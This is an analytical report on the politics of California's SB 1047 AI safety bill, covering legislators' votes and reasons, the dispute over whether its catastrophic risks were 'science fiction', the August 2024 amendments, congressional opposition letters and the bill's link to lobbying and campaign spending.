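The April 23 transcript suggests that arguments about catastrophic risk persuaded at least one senator, though the Senate's tallies gave no sign of this. Wilk, a Republican, told Wiener that he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because much of the subject was "over our heads". He said he had since read a lot about AI and had come to see it as "potentially very dangerous". He added that the federal government wasn't acting and that he would rather "err on the side of safety than innovation". He voted for the bill that day and again on the floor in May.

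Wilk's shift is close to what persuasion should look like. He held back, learned about the danger, and then supported a bill by a member of the other party. The text had changed in the meantime, but the changes were mostly legal clarifications, and he mentioned none of them. He credited his own reading, so the sponsors' testimony may have had little influence on him.

The effect doesn't seem to have lasted, since the tally suggests that all nine Republican senators, including Wilk, voted no on August 29. He probably still thought AI was dangerous but went along with his party or came to dislike this bill, though he may have changed his mind about AI again.

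Niello, the other senator who didn't vote in the Judiciary Committee on April 2, was convinced that AI was dangerous before the first hearing ended. He urged people to watch *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on the astronauts. "It seemed fanciful then, but it's real," he said. He told Wiener that he couldn't support the bill as it stood but wouldn't oppose it, out of respect for the effort. He didn't vote in May either, and he too probably voted no in August. More arguments about the danger wouldn't have won his vote, because he doubted that a California law could help.

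### Who made the science-fiction charge?

The Chamber of Progress made the charge most bluntly, dismissing the bill as built on "science fiction fantasies". Its witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee was much milder. She said that the bill raised "legitimate concerns about AI development" but wrongly regulated the companies that build models instead of harmful uses of them. She came closest to calling the bill science fiction when she complained that developers would have to foresee "hypothetical third party misuse" before they knew what a model could do.

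CalChamber didn't call the danger imaginary either. Its lobbyists told both Senate committees that they shared Wiener's goal of safe AI. The staff analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) quotes a letter in which the industry coalition led by CalChamber referred to "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The coalition complained that a bill aimed at the largest models would miss these risks.

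Ridicule gives reporters a good quote, but in a committee room it would have insulted a senior senator in front of colleagues who had just praised him, and probably annoyed members such as Niello who took the danger seriously. Opponents also didn't need it, because arguing that the bill is unworkable can win over members whether or not they fear AI.

In June, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company made a subtler version of the charge, describing AI in a way that made fear of it sound silly. He told the Assembly privacy committee that AI was "linear algebra", the kind taught in high school, and that the state should punish harmful uses of mathematics rather than regulate the mathematics itself. He worried that his company would be liable if an arsonist used a forecast to choose a dry day for starting a forest fire, but admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current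 model.

Bauer-Kahan had used the same idea for the opposite purpose four months earlier. At an informational hearing on February 27, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she said AI was "just math" and that people could therefore understand and regulate it. In June she answered the forecaster by pointing out that humans had reached the moon before they built today's AI, so AI was hardly simple math. Wiener said the algebra in these models operated on a scale far beyond anyone's homework. They were right to reject the argument, because knowing that AI is made of math, like knowing that a bomb is made of chemicals, doesn't tell you how much damage it can do.

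Committee members also heard a more respectable form of the charge at the February hearing. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, warned them not to focus too heavily on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. She said simpler systems had been making decisions about people for decades, often without their knowledge. Bauer-Kahan's list of worries that day included fake nude pictures of students at a Beverly Hills school, copied artwork, political disinformation and biased decisions, but not pandemics or power failures. The hearing wasn't about any particular bill, but it introduced the contrast between present and future harms that Representative Lofgren drew in August.

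Of the twelve members who spoke at the three hearings on the bill, Irwin came closest to repeating the charge. She told Wiener that many opponents thought the bill "premature before the risks are known" and asked what harm there would be in waiting. She didn't say she shared their view. Min joked that watching *Terminator 2* had given him some familiarity with AI, apologised for the joke, and voted for the bill. Nobody made the charge in the Assembly floor debate on August 28, because all five members who spoke supported the bill.

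### How well did supporters answer it?

Wiener mainly answered by describing the dangers as concrete and familiar. He talked about a model that could shut down the electric grid for six months or help someone build a biological weapon. The bill counted cyberattack damage only above $500 million. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the bill concerned "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk", and Bauer-Kahan added that nobody had complained to her about its definition of a critical harm.

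This was a good reply to people who thought the bill was about killer robots, but a weaker one to people who thought the harms were unlikely. Someone can agree that a six-month blackout would be terrible and still doubt that an AI model might cause one.

For evidence, Wiener used a real event, not science fiction. He told the April 23 hearing that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. But he had also said that the bill would cover only models more powerful than any that existed in April 2024, so it would not have covered the 2022 model. The example shows that AI can help with chemical weapons, and it also supports CalChamber's complaint that computing power is a poor measure of danger.

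Wiener's reassurances to startups raised the same difficulty. On April 2 he said that the bill "only regulates systems that don't even exist yet", adding that they soon would. Ari Kagan, an AI startup founder who testified for Economic Security California Action, told the Assembly committee that current models did not pose these risks but that the next generation might. By making such statements, supporters helped calm small companies but also conceded part of the charge that the danger was speculative, since nobody had yet built the machines. They could still argue that a forecast differs from a fantasy and that protections, like flood defences, should be built in advance.

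Wiener and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, also told senators that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Both had won computing's highest prize for the research behind modern AI. Their support showed that the fear didn't come from science fiction, and it probably mattered to members like Wilk and Min, who said they didn't understand the technology. But Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, opposed the bill, and members had no easy way to decide which expert to believe.

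A better answer was that leading developers had publicly promised, at a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, to test their most powerful models for severe risks. Wiener cited these promises to show that the testing in his bill was realistic, and Kagan named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had made them. The promises also make it awkward for the same industry to call the danger a fantasy, though they don't prove it is real, since a company might promise to test for an imaginary danger to look responsible. One could object that no law is needed if companies already run the tests. Wiener responded that nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or how strong the pressure for profit would be.

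The companies' promises also allowed supporters to argue that the bill would cost little. Irwin asked how long the tests took. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, said they took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is at most a few per cent of the training budget.

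On these figures, a member could support testing without thinking a disaster was likely. A $5 million test pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, and a much smaller cut would be enough if the disaster would also kill thousands of people. Nobody at the hearing made this calculation, and opponents would have rejected it because they thought the real costs were lawsuits and abandoned projects. Someone who put the chance of such a disaster at one in a million would also still think the test a waste of money.

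Wiener argued that the bill's legal risk was small too. He told Patterson that its liability was "dramatically narrower" than what companies already faced, because only the attorney general could sue under it. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. The bill would therefore have added a narrow legal risk to the existing ones.

When Irwin asked Wiener about waiting, he replied that lawmakers had waited to see what social media and data collection would do, and by the time they knew, the harm was done. Kagan said that the state shouldn't wait for an AI version of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, a comparison he repeated to lawmakers in July, according to CalMatters. That is the best reply to the claim that the bill was premature, because if the harm is a catastrophe, waiting for proof means waiting for the catastrophe. But it doesn't show that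 a catastrophe is coming, and Irwin had asked about a bill that came "before the risks are known". Wiener gave her no evidence about AI, and went from social media to how lightly the bill would regulate.

### What staff wrote and members left out

Committee staff wrote about human extinction much more openly than anyone spoke about it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis described regulation as "especially urgent" because of the existential risks many people see in AI. It quoted the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the one-sentence statement in which leading researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that people might lose control of AI systems,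 which could result in human extinction.

No one used the word "extinction" when discussing SB 1047 at the three hearings. Calvin's organisation was affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement and quoted it in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. But in his two minutes before that committee, Calvin talked about financial meltdowns, cyberattacks and weapons. Members had to read the analysis to find the more alarming case. Supporters may have decided that mentioning extinction would invite the charge they wanted to avoid.

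It is hard to know how many legislators read the Assembly committee's analysis. Patterson praised the committee's staff but said their analysis wasn't a short read, and joked that he had almost asked ChatGPT to turn it into a picture.

In the Assembly analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, staff were also franker about uncertainty than either side's witnesses. They considered whether GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, could cause a critical harm, and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." They thought that a model of that size might become dangerous as training methods improved, but also that models ten times larger, the ones the bill would cover, might turn out to be "completely harmless". Their solution was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. Staff took the science-fiction charge more seriously than most people who replied to it, because they admitted that the danger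 might not appear and gave the state a way to narrow the law if it didn't.

Most of the analysis dealt with drafting. CalChamber had pointed out that developers could escape the bill's duties by certifying a model as safe, but had to do so before training it, when there was nothing to test. Staff agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption. They also narrowed an exclusion for harms that would be easy to cause without AI, because the bill might not have covered a robot on "a stabbing spree" if its maker could have used a knife instead. Members focused on the wording too. Umberg's questions in April and Patterson's in June were about what the text meant and whether anyone had had time to read it.

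### The members who voted no

Irwin left the fullest record of any Democrat who voted no on the Assembly floor, and it consists almost entirely of questions. She was informed about AI and open to regulating it. She had co-chaired a national task force of state legislators on AI and was carrying her own bill to require developers to publish information about their training data.

In June she asked about waiting, hiring, the cost of tests, the effects of slower innovation and Congress's plans. By August Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division, the new agency she had doubted the state could staff. If staffing had been her main objection, she should have found the bill easier to support. Her questions about timing and Congress remained, and they are more likely to have decided her vote. But she had also called the division a good idea, and its removal may have disappointed her. Kagan told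 CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass.

LegiScan lists Hoover and Patterson, both Republicans, as absent from the June vote. The transcript shows that both questioned Wiener at the hearing, so they either left early or chose not to vote. Patterson said that he was "not saying I'm going to oppose the bill" and that its aim wasn't "crazy", but he wanted more time. He said people had been standing outside his office the day before, trying to work out what the latest amendments did. He voted no on the floor ten weeks later. Either the people he consulted talked him out of supporting the bill, or the request for time had been a polite way of declining.

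None of the other six Democrats who voted no spoke about the bill at the June hearing or gave a reason on the floor. Their silence is limited evidence of what they thought, because most members had little chance to speak. The Assembly's two policy committees had 23 seats between them, and Bauer-Kahan held one on each, so at most 22 of the 79 members could question Wiener as part of a policy committee. Everyone else had only the short floor debate in August. Mathis, one of the two Republicans who voted aye, used it to speak for the bill. A Democrat could vote no without speaking, and speaking against the bill would have meant attacking a colleague's bill in front of the whole house.

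### Why the reasons on record may not be the real ones

Committee members speak to a bill's author in person, and that author may soon vote on their own bills, so they tend to offer compliments and mild doubts. Niello praised Wiener for taking on a big issue and Durazo praised his courage, but neither remark is much evidence of how they would vote. Members who oppose a bill also have reason to choose a safe objection, such as an unclear definition, because a legislator who laughed at the danger on camera might regret it after the first serious accident. A member who privately thought the bill was science fiction would probably have complained about its wording, so the absence of the charge from members' speeches doesn't show that it had no effect.

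Much of the persuasion also went unrecorded. Umberg said on April 2 that his committee had received only two letters against the bill but that he had had "a bazillion phone calls". Callers could make arguments they wouldn't have made at a hearing.

At some stages, legislators recorded no reasons. On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with its most important amendments while going through a suspense file of 315 Senate bills. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the chair, Buffy Wicks, announces many of the bills as passing "with Republicans not voting", without calling on members one by one. Such a missing vote reflects an arrangement between the parties and is not evidence of what any member thought.

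Supporters pointed to public opinion. In a press release on the California State Senate's website after a floor vote, Calvin said that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill and that it was great to see lawmakers agree. No member had mentioned public opinion at any of the three hearings. Members may well have considered it, but any sponsor who wanted to win the next vote might also have cited public support.

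No member said they were voting aye because the governor could veto the bill. Several did say that other legislators would fix it. Umberg called his committee's vote the first step in a very long journey, and Wahab spoke of the first of many conversations. Min expected budget pressure to cut the bill down. In June, Bauer-Kahan left the dispute over liability to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which would hear the bill next. Each of them could vote aye on a text they expected someone else to change. By late August no committees were left to change it, and a member who still had doubts could leave them only to the governor. Relying on a veto would have been an odd thing to admit in public, so the lack of any such statement is weak evidence that nobody was doing so.

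## Did amendments and outside letters change votes on SB 1047?

Senator Wiener made his biggest concessions on August 15, 2024, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a softer version of SB 1047. The same day, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Governor Newsom to veto it. The Assembly voted on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Opposition grew during those two weeks despite the concessions, and the letters from Congress are one possible reason.

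### What Wiener gave up

Most of the main changes came from a list of requests by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, which had offered several weeks earlier to support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the requests included abolishing the Frontier Model Division, removing legal terms such as "perjury", and ending penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk to the public.

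According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener dropped the division and gave its three main jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, wrote that the change addressed concerns about the overhead of a new institution. Pluribus News noted that it was also likely to make the bill cheaper, which matters in a committee that judges bills by their cost.

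When Wiener eliminated the division, most of its powers survived in another agency, and the state's guidance for auditors, which had been optional, became binding. From the New World, a blog hostile to the bill, was therefore partly right to say that he had eliminated the division "in name only." But it was wrong to say that he had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models, because the board already appears above the division in the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

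Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, and other critics said that requiring developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury could send them to jail, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The amended bill instead required a statement to the attorney general and created no new crime, though existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied.

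Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. A duty to give reasonable assurance that a model won't cause a disaster sounds close to a guarantee. Reasonable care is the usual standard in accident law, and a developer meets it by taking the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, even if something still goes wrong. Calvin doesn't credit anyone in particular with asking for the change, but it partly addressed Representative Lofgren's complaint about the lack of reliable tests.

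The last major change allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only if a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The earlier text had allowed penalties for breaking the rules even if no harm resulted. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop.

Smaller amendments both loosened and tightened the bill. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under it, a concession to startups and to developers who build on openly released models. Developers also had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, which they previously had to send only to the state.

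### Who moved afterwards

Anthropic did roughly what it had said it would. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. He wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Wiener had kept several provisions that Anthropic disliked, including short deadlines for reporting incidents and a requirement that cloud providers identify their customers.

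Anthropic's response is the clearest example of redrafting changing a position. Anthropic had named the clauses it wanted changed, Wiener changed many of them, and Anthropic's position shifted within a week. Its view of the danger had not changed, since it had also called the risks real in its first letter. But Anthropic had no vote, and it wrote to the governor rather than to the Assembly. A doubtful Assembly member who read the letter would have found both an argument for voting aye and a page of remaining problems.

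The other big developers didn't follow. OpenAI came out against the bill in the week after the amendments (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*). It wanted the federal government to set the rules, which no amendment to a state bill could achieve. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI.

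Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced his support for SB 1047 on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote, calling it "a tough call", according to KQED. His support was unexpected and gave the bill's backers a famous ally from an industry that was presumed to oppose it. But it may have done little to persuade Assembly Democrats in 2024.

Investors didn't change their position either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hold back innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Tan had heard Wiener defend the bill in person in late July, and told a reporter afterwards that he hadn't changed his mind. On August 27 a coalition of groups asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They accepted that supporters had made the amendments in good faith,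 but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse".

That objection was to the bill's design, so Wiener couldn't meet it by rewriting clauses. He could satisfy a company that disliked particular powers and penalties, but most opponents wanted a different kind of law or no state law at all.

Amodei wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to needless burdens "until very late in the process". If he was right, the same amendments might have done more in April, before companies and their trade groups had taken public positions.

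### What the members of Congress argued

Lofgren signed three letters against the bill. She wrote alone to Wiener on August 7. On August 15 she and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. On August 19 Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly.

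The August 15 letter went out before the committee acted, so its eight signers were judging the old text. In a later letter to the Speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" and praised the new duty to publish safety plans, but still asked the legislature not to pass the bill. The other six signers of the first letter had just four days to read the new text and may never have been asked to sign the second, so their absence doesn't show that the amendments had won them over.

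In an August 16 statement, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported speculation that she was trying to weaken Wiener, who might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied on KQED that her opposition had anything to do with elections. Her motive doesn't matter much here, because a Democrat who wanted to vote no could use her statement as justification either way.

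The letters made three separate arguments, and the August amendments could answer only one of them.

Opponents argued that the evidence for the bill's feared risks was weak, a more serious version of the charge that those risks were science fiction. The eight members of Congress told Newsom that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over proven harms such as deepfakes. Lofgren and Eshoo added that researchers disagreed even about basic definitions, and cited work that had debunked claims that language models suddenly gain new abilities.

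Anthropic agreed that safety research was young but disagreed about what the legislature should do in the meantime. It thought the law should not prescribe methods while the research was at this stage, but should make companies invest in the research and publish their plans. Anthropic saw a need for this because its work with experts in biology and cybersecurity suggested that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

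Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument that didn't depend on the danger being unlikely. They wrote that the country should stop people making biological or chemical weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. A California law wouldn't stop someone in another state from releasing a dangerous model on the internet. This is a serious objection to the bill as a defence against weapons, though controls on laboratory equipment don't protect against cyberattacks.

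In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren said she feared the bill's liability rules would stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. She also warned that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She cited a July report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

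The amendments protected people who made modest changes to an existing model and made clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. Lofgren and Eshoo weren't satisfied. They thought a company that feared a lawsuit might still keep its best models closed, and that large companies would end up shaping rules that only large companies had to follow.

Lofgren and Eshoo told the Speaker that AI regulation belonged with the federal government because AI involved national competition with China and would need international agreements. They noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against Congress. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was acting. Anthropic also thought that national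 security risks might belong with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Supporters also sent letters. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on the same day that Lofgren wrote to Wiener. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". A member who wanted to follow an expert or a prominent name could find one on either side.

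### Testing the timeline

| Date in 2024 | Event | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee passes it | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it | 9–1 |
| August 7 | Lofgren writes to Wiener | |
| August 15 | Eight House Democrats write to Newsom | |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes the amended bill | 11–3 |
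| August 16 | Pelosi opposes the bill | |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Eshoo write to Speaker Rivas | |
| August 21 | Anthropic says benefits likely outweigh costs; OpenAI opposes the bill the same week | |
| August 26 | Musk supports the bill | |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate accepts the changes | 30–9 |

Senate support for SB 1047 barely changed after amendments made the bill milder, falling from 32 ayes in May to 30. The noes rose, but most of the new ones probably came from Republicans who hadn't supported the bill in May either, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the amendments failed.

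Amendments could also have gained Wiener at most two more Democratic votes in the Senate, because 30 of the 32 Democrats there had already voted aye in May.

The Assembly held no earlier floor vote, but its committee votes suggest that Republican opposition had hardened by the time Wiener softened the bill. KQED reported that the Appropriations Committee split along party lines on August 15, so its three no votes came from Republicans. They voted before Pelosi's statement, the letter to Speaker Rivas and OpenAI's announcement. The share of no votes rose only slightly, from 21% of the votes cast in the committee to 25% on the floor 13 days later, although 14 committee votes are too few for a precise comparison.

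The later events might explain the seven Democratic no votes, especially Irwin's, since she had voted aye in June. Democratic members of Congress had meanwhile made it respectable for a Democrat to oppose Wiener's bill, and industry made sure that legislators heard about their opposition. CalChamber (2024) published an article featuring Lofgren's first letter two days after she sent it. Legislators with little time and no technical background often take cues from people they trust, and Lofgren was a fellow Democrat who had helped write one of the first federal AI laws.

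The no votes mostly didn't cluster in the home areas of the politicians who opposed the bill, which suggests that members weren't following the politicians closest to them. Ash Kalra, Alex Lee and Marc Berman, whose districts include parts of San Jose, Fremont and Palo Alto, all voted aye, although Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo represented the same region. Both Assembly members from San Francisco, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, also voted aye despite opposition from Pelosi and the city's mayor, London Breed, though they had a strong reason to support Wiener because San Francisco was his home too. Speaker Rivas voted for the bill after receiving a letter asking him to stop it.

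Irwin is a better case for the letters' influence. Lofgren argued at length for two points, about waiting and about Congress, that Irwin had already raised in June. The letters can't have caused those doubts, but they may have made it easier for Irwin to act on them.

Wider publicity could have had a similar effect without persuading anyone. Members can easily withhold a vote on a bill that passes quietly in May. By late August, SB 1047 had divided famous scientists and made national news, so lobbyists and reporters were going to look up how each member voted, and more members would have wanted a definite position on record. This explanation fits the Senate well, where missing votes fell from seven to one, but it fits the Assembly badly, since 13 members who were at the Capitol still didn't vote.

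The amendments may also have kept votes that Wiener would otherwise have lost, though the vote tally can't show whether they did. The bill would have failed without them if eight of the 48 Assembly members who voted aye would not have supported a version with the new agency and the perjury clause. That is plausible, because the bill needed eight calls for votes to reach 41. But six Democrats on the privacy committee voted aye in June on the harsher text and again in August on the amended one, so those six didn't need the concessions.

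The concessions probably mattered most in the Appropriations Committee. Its leaders could have let the bill die on the suspense file, but they passed it with the amendments attached. Whether they would have passed it unamended is unknown. If not, the amendments did more for SB 1047 than anything said about catastrophic risk that summer, even if they changed no votes on the floor.

### The Democrats running for other offices

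Three of the seven Democrats who voted no were running for a different office that November. Evan Low was running for the seat in Congress that Eshoo was giving up, and Luz Rivas for the one that Cárdenas was giving up. Eshoo and Cárdenas had both signed the August 15 letter. Kevin McCarty was running for mayor of Sacramento.

Ambition could have influenced votes in several ways. Low wanted to represent part of Silicon Valley, where many voters and donors work in technology. Rivas faced a Republican in a heavily Democratic district and had little to fear from voters, but she may have wanted to agree with her future colleagues. Either candidate would have gained more from voting no than from not voting. This explanation fits McCarty less well, because AI was hardly an issue for the next mayor of Sacramento.

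Five other candidates voted aye: Laura Friedman, who was also running for Congress; Brian Maienschein, who was running for San Diego city attorney; and Tim Grayson, Eloise Gómez Reyes and Akilah Weber, Democrats who were running for the state Senate. In total, three of the eight candidates who were present voted no (38%), compared with four of the other 52 Democrats (8%).

If the seven no votes had been spread at random among the 60 Democrats present, at least three of the eight candidates would have voted no about 4% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but it depends on very few people. If one of those three had voted aye, the chance of finding at least two candidates among the six remaining noes would be about 18%. Searching a list of no voters for a shared trait also tends to turn one up, whether or not it affected their votes.

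Ting was also leaving the Assembly, but he voted for the bill. His vote weakens the idea that leaving could matter more than seeking another office because departing members have less to fear from the Assembly's leaders. The California State Assembly's Journal records a ceremony in his honour that afternoon, about an hour before he voted.

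## How much did lobbying and campaign money count?

Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous two decades combined. It opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September, so CalMatters counted the bill as a win for the company. But most of Google's lobbying money that year went to a dispute about journalism, and SB 1047 passed both houses despite whatever Google spent against it.

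### How to read a lobbying report

Organisations that employ lobbyists in California report their total spending to the state every quarter and list the bills they tried to influence, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each bill. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that writes the reporting rules, tells filers in its *Lobbying Manual* (2019) to leave out bills they only monitored. A listed bill may therefore account for anything from one phone call to most of the budget.

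Under the FPPC's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, employers must name any outside recipient of $2,500 or more, such as a trade association, but report rent and other office costs as a lump sum. Hired lobbying firms must list the bills they worked on for each client, according to the FPPC's *Reporting by Lobbying Firms*. These reports show who lobbied on SB 1047, but not how hard they tried, and California doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which offices they visited, according to CalMatters. That is a serious gap, because the obvious test of lobbying would be to compare each member's meetings with the member's vote.

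A large lobbying total can be uninformative, as in Google's report for July to September 2024. The figures come from LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*.

| Part of the report | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total for the quarter | $10.7 million |
| Paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association | $7 million |
| Paid to the California Taxpayers Association | $2.75 million |
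| Everything else | About $950,000 |

The two associations spent almost all of the money on advertising firms and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large technology platforms help pay for California journalism. Google spent at most about $950,000 on SB 1047, unless some of that $9.75 million also went towards fighting it.

The true figure is probably much lower, because Google listed more than 30 bills, along with the governor's office and several state agencies. An equal split would come to about $32,000 a bill. Google's other spending rose by roughly $690,000 that summer, from an average of $261,000 a quarter earlier in the year, but the journalism bills presumably account for part of the increase.

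Senator Wiener told reporters that Google's work against SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and happened mostly online. Wiener wrote the bill and had good reason to blame a rich opponent for its veto, so his remark is more believable than most explanations politicians give after losing.

Even a correct figure for SB 1047 would not show whether Google was trying to influence legislators or the governor, because the quarter covers both August, when legislators voted, and September, when only the governor's decision remained. Totals for the whole industry are even less reliable, because Google and the Computer & Communications Industry Association both had to report the same $7 million. CalMatters estimated that lobbying spending in California totaled about $540 million in 2024 and warned that its figure counts some payments twice.

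### What the two sides spent

Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one. The opponents included AI companies, trade groups and investment firms. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024.

The table shows spending on all state lobbying, not just on AI bills. The figures for 2025, when SB 53 passed, and OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google's and Meta's 2024 figures come from LAist.

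| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $11.2 million by September | More than $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 in July to September | At least $4.6 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Less than in 2025 | $300,000, a record for the firm |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |

Spending was a poor guide to influence on the text of SB 1047. Anthropic, whose requests led to most of the August amendments, reported no state lobbying expenses that year. But Wiener wanted the support of a leading developer, and Anthropic might give it.

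Trade groups' totals are even harder to assign to one bill. KQED found that the California Chamber of Commerce spent a little under $1.2 million lobbying on more than 100 bills in the first quarter of 2024. That is less than $12,000 a bill on average. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also lobby for many companies on many subjects, so a company's own report understates the pressure it can apply.

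The three groups that sponsored SB 1047 (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) also didn't have to break down their lobbying by bill. For a rough comparison, TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, less than a twentieth of what Meta spent on lobbying. But sponsors work alongside the bill's author, an advantage that opponents can't easily buy.

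Meta spent far more on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 than in any year since it began there in 2010. In July it put $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who wanted fewer AI regulations. A month later, shortly before the final votes on SB 53, it gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 legislators. Meta and Google each put $5 million into another committee, California Leads. CalMatters estimated that AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent more than $39 million on California politics that year, about as much as the oil and gas industry.

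SB 53 passed anyway, but lobbying may still have weakened it, since a company can gain more from deleting a clause than from a few extra no votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records amendments that removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Industry had reason to want both changes, but the bill's author might also have wanted them to avoid another veto.

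Companies also make what Californians call behested payments, which are donations to charities and other causes at a politician's request. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of officials including Newsom and legislators from both parties. Newsom's spokesperson said such contributions don't influence the governor or any state decision. Google made one, for $10,000, at Wiener's request while he was trying to pass SB 53. That payment seems unlikely to have been a bribe to weaken the bill, which shows how hard it is to infer a donor's purpose from a list of payments.

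### Did members who took the money vote differently?

On September 13, 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, according to LAist. The cheques averaged about $2,700. Both houses had finished voting on SB 1047 two weeks earlier, so receiving the money could not have changed any votes, though it could have been a reward for them, or legislators could have hoped for it when they voted.

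Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, was one of the recipients, and she voted for SB 1047. She had also shelved her own journalism bill that August, after negotiating a deal that cost Google less than the bill might have. If her cheque was a reward, it was more likely for the journalism deal than for anything to do with AI.

A proper test would compare the share who received a cheque from Google among the seven Democrats who voted no, the seven who were at the Capitol but didn't vote, and the 46 who voted aye. About a third of all legislators received one. If Google gave without regard to the SB 1047 vote, two or three of the seven noes and about 15 of the ayes should have received one. Four recipients among the noes would be unremarkable, since luck alone would produce four or more about 16% of the time. Luck would produce five or more only about 4% of the time,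 so that result would deserve an explanation.

The money might still not have caused the no votes. Cottie Petrie-Norris's business-friendly record would make her a natural recipient in any year. Companies like to stay on good terms with privacy committee members such as Jacqui Irwin, however those members vote. Evan Low had Silicon Valley employers to consider. Each might have received technology money and voted no for the same underlying reason.

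State records would also miss contributions to the congressional campaigns of Low and Luz Rivas. Federal law bars corporations from giving to congressional candidates, but their executives and employees may give as individuals. A comparison based only on state contributions could therefore make these two of the seven look less dependent on the industry than they were.

Following the same members over several years would be more convincing. If donations changed votes, members who began to receive technology money should have become less willing to regulate the industry, while similar members who received none should not have changed. Two or three AI bills a year are too few to make this comparison.

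### What research on lobbying has found

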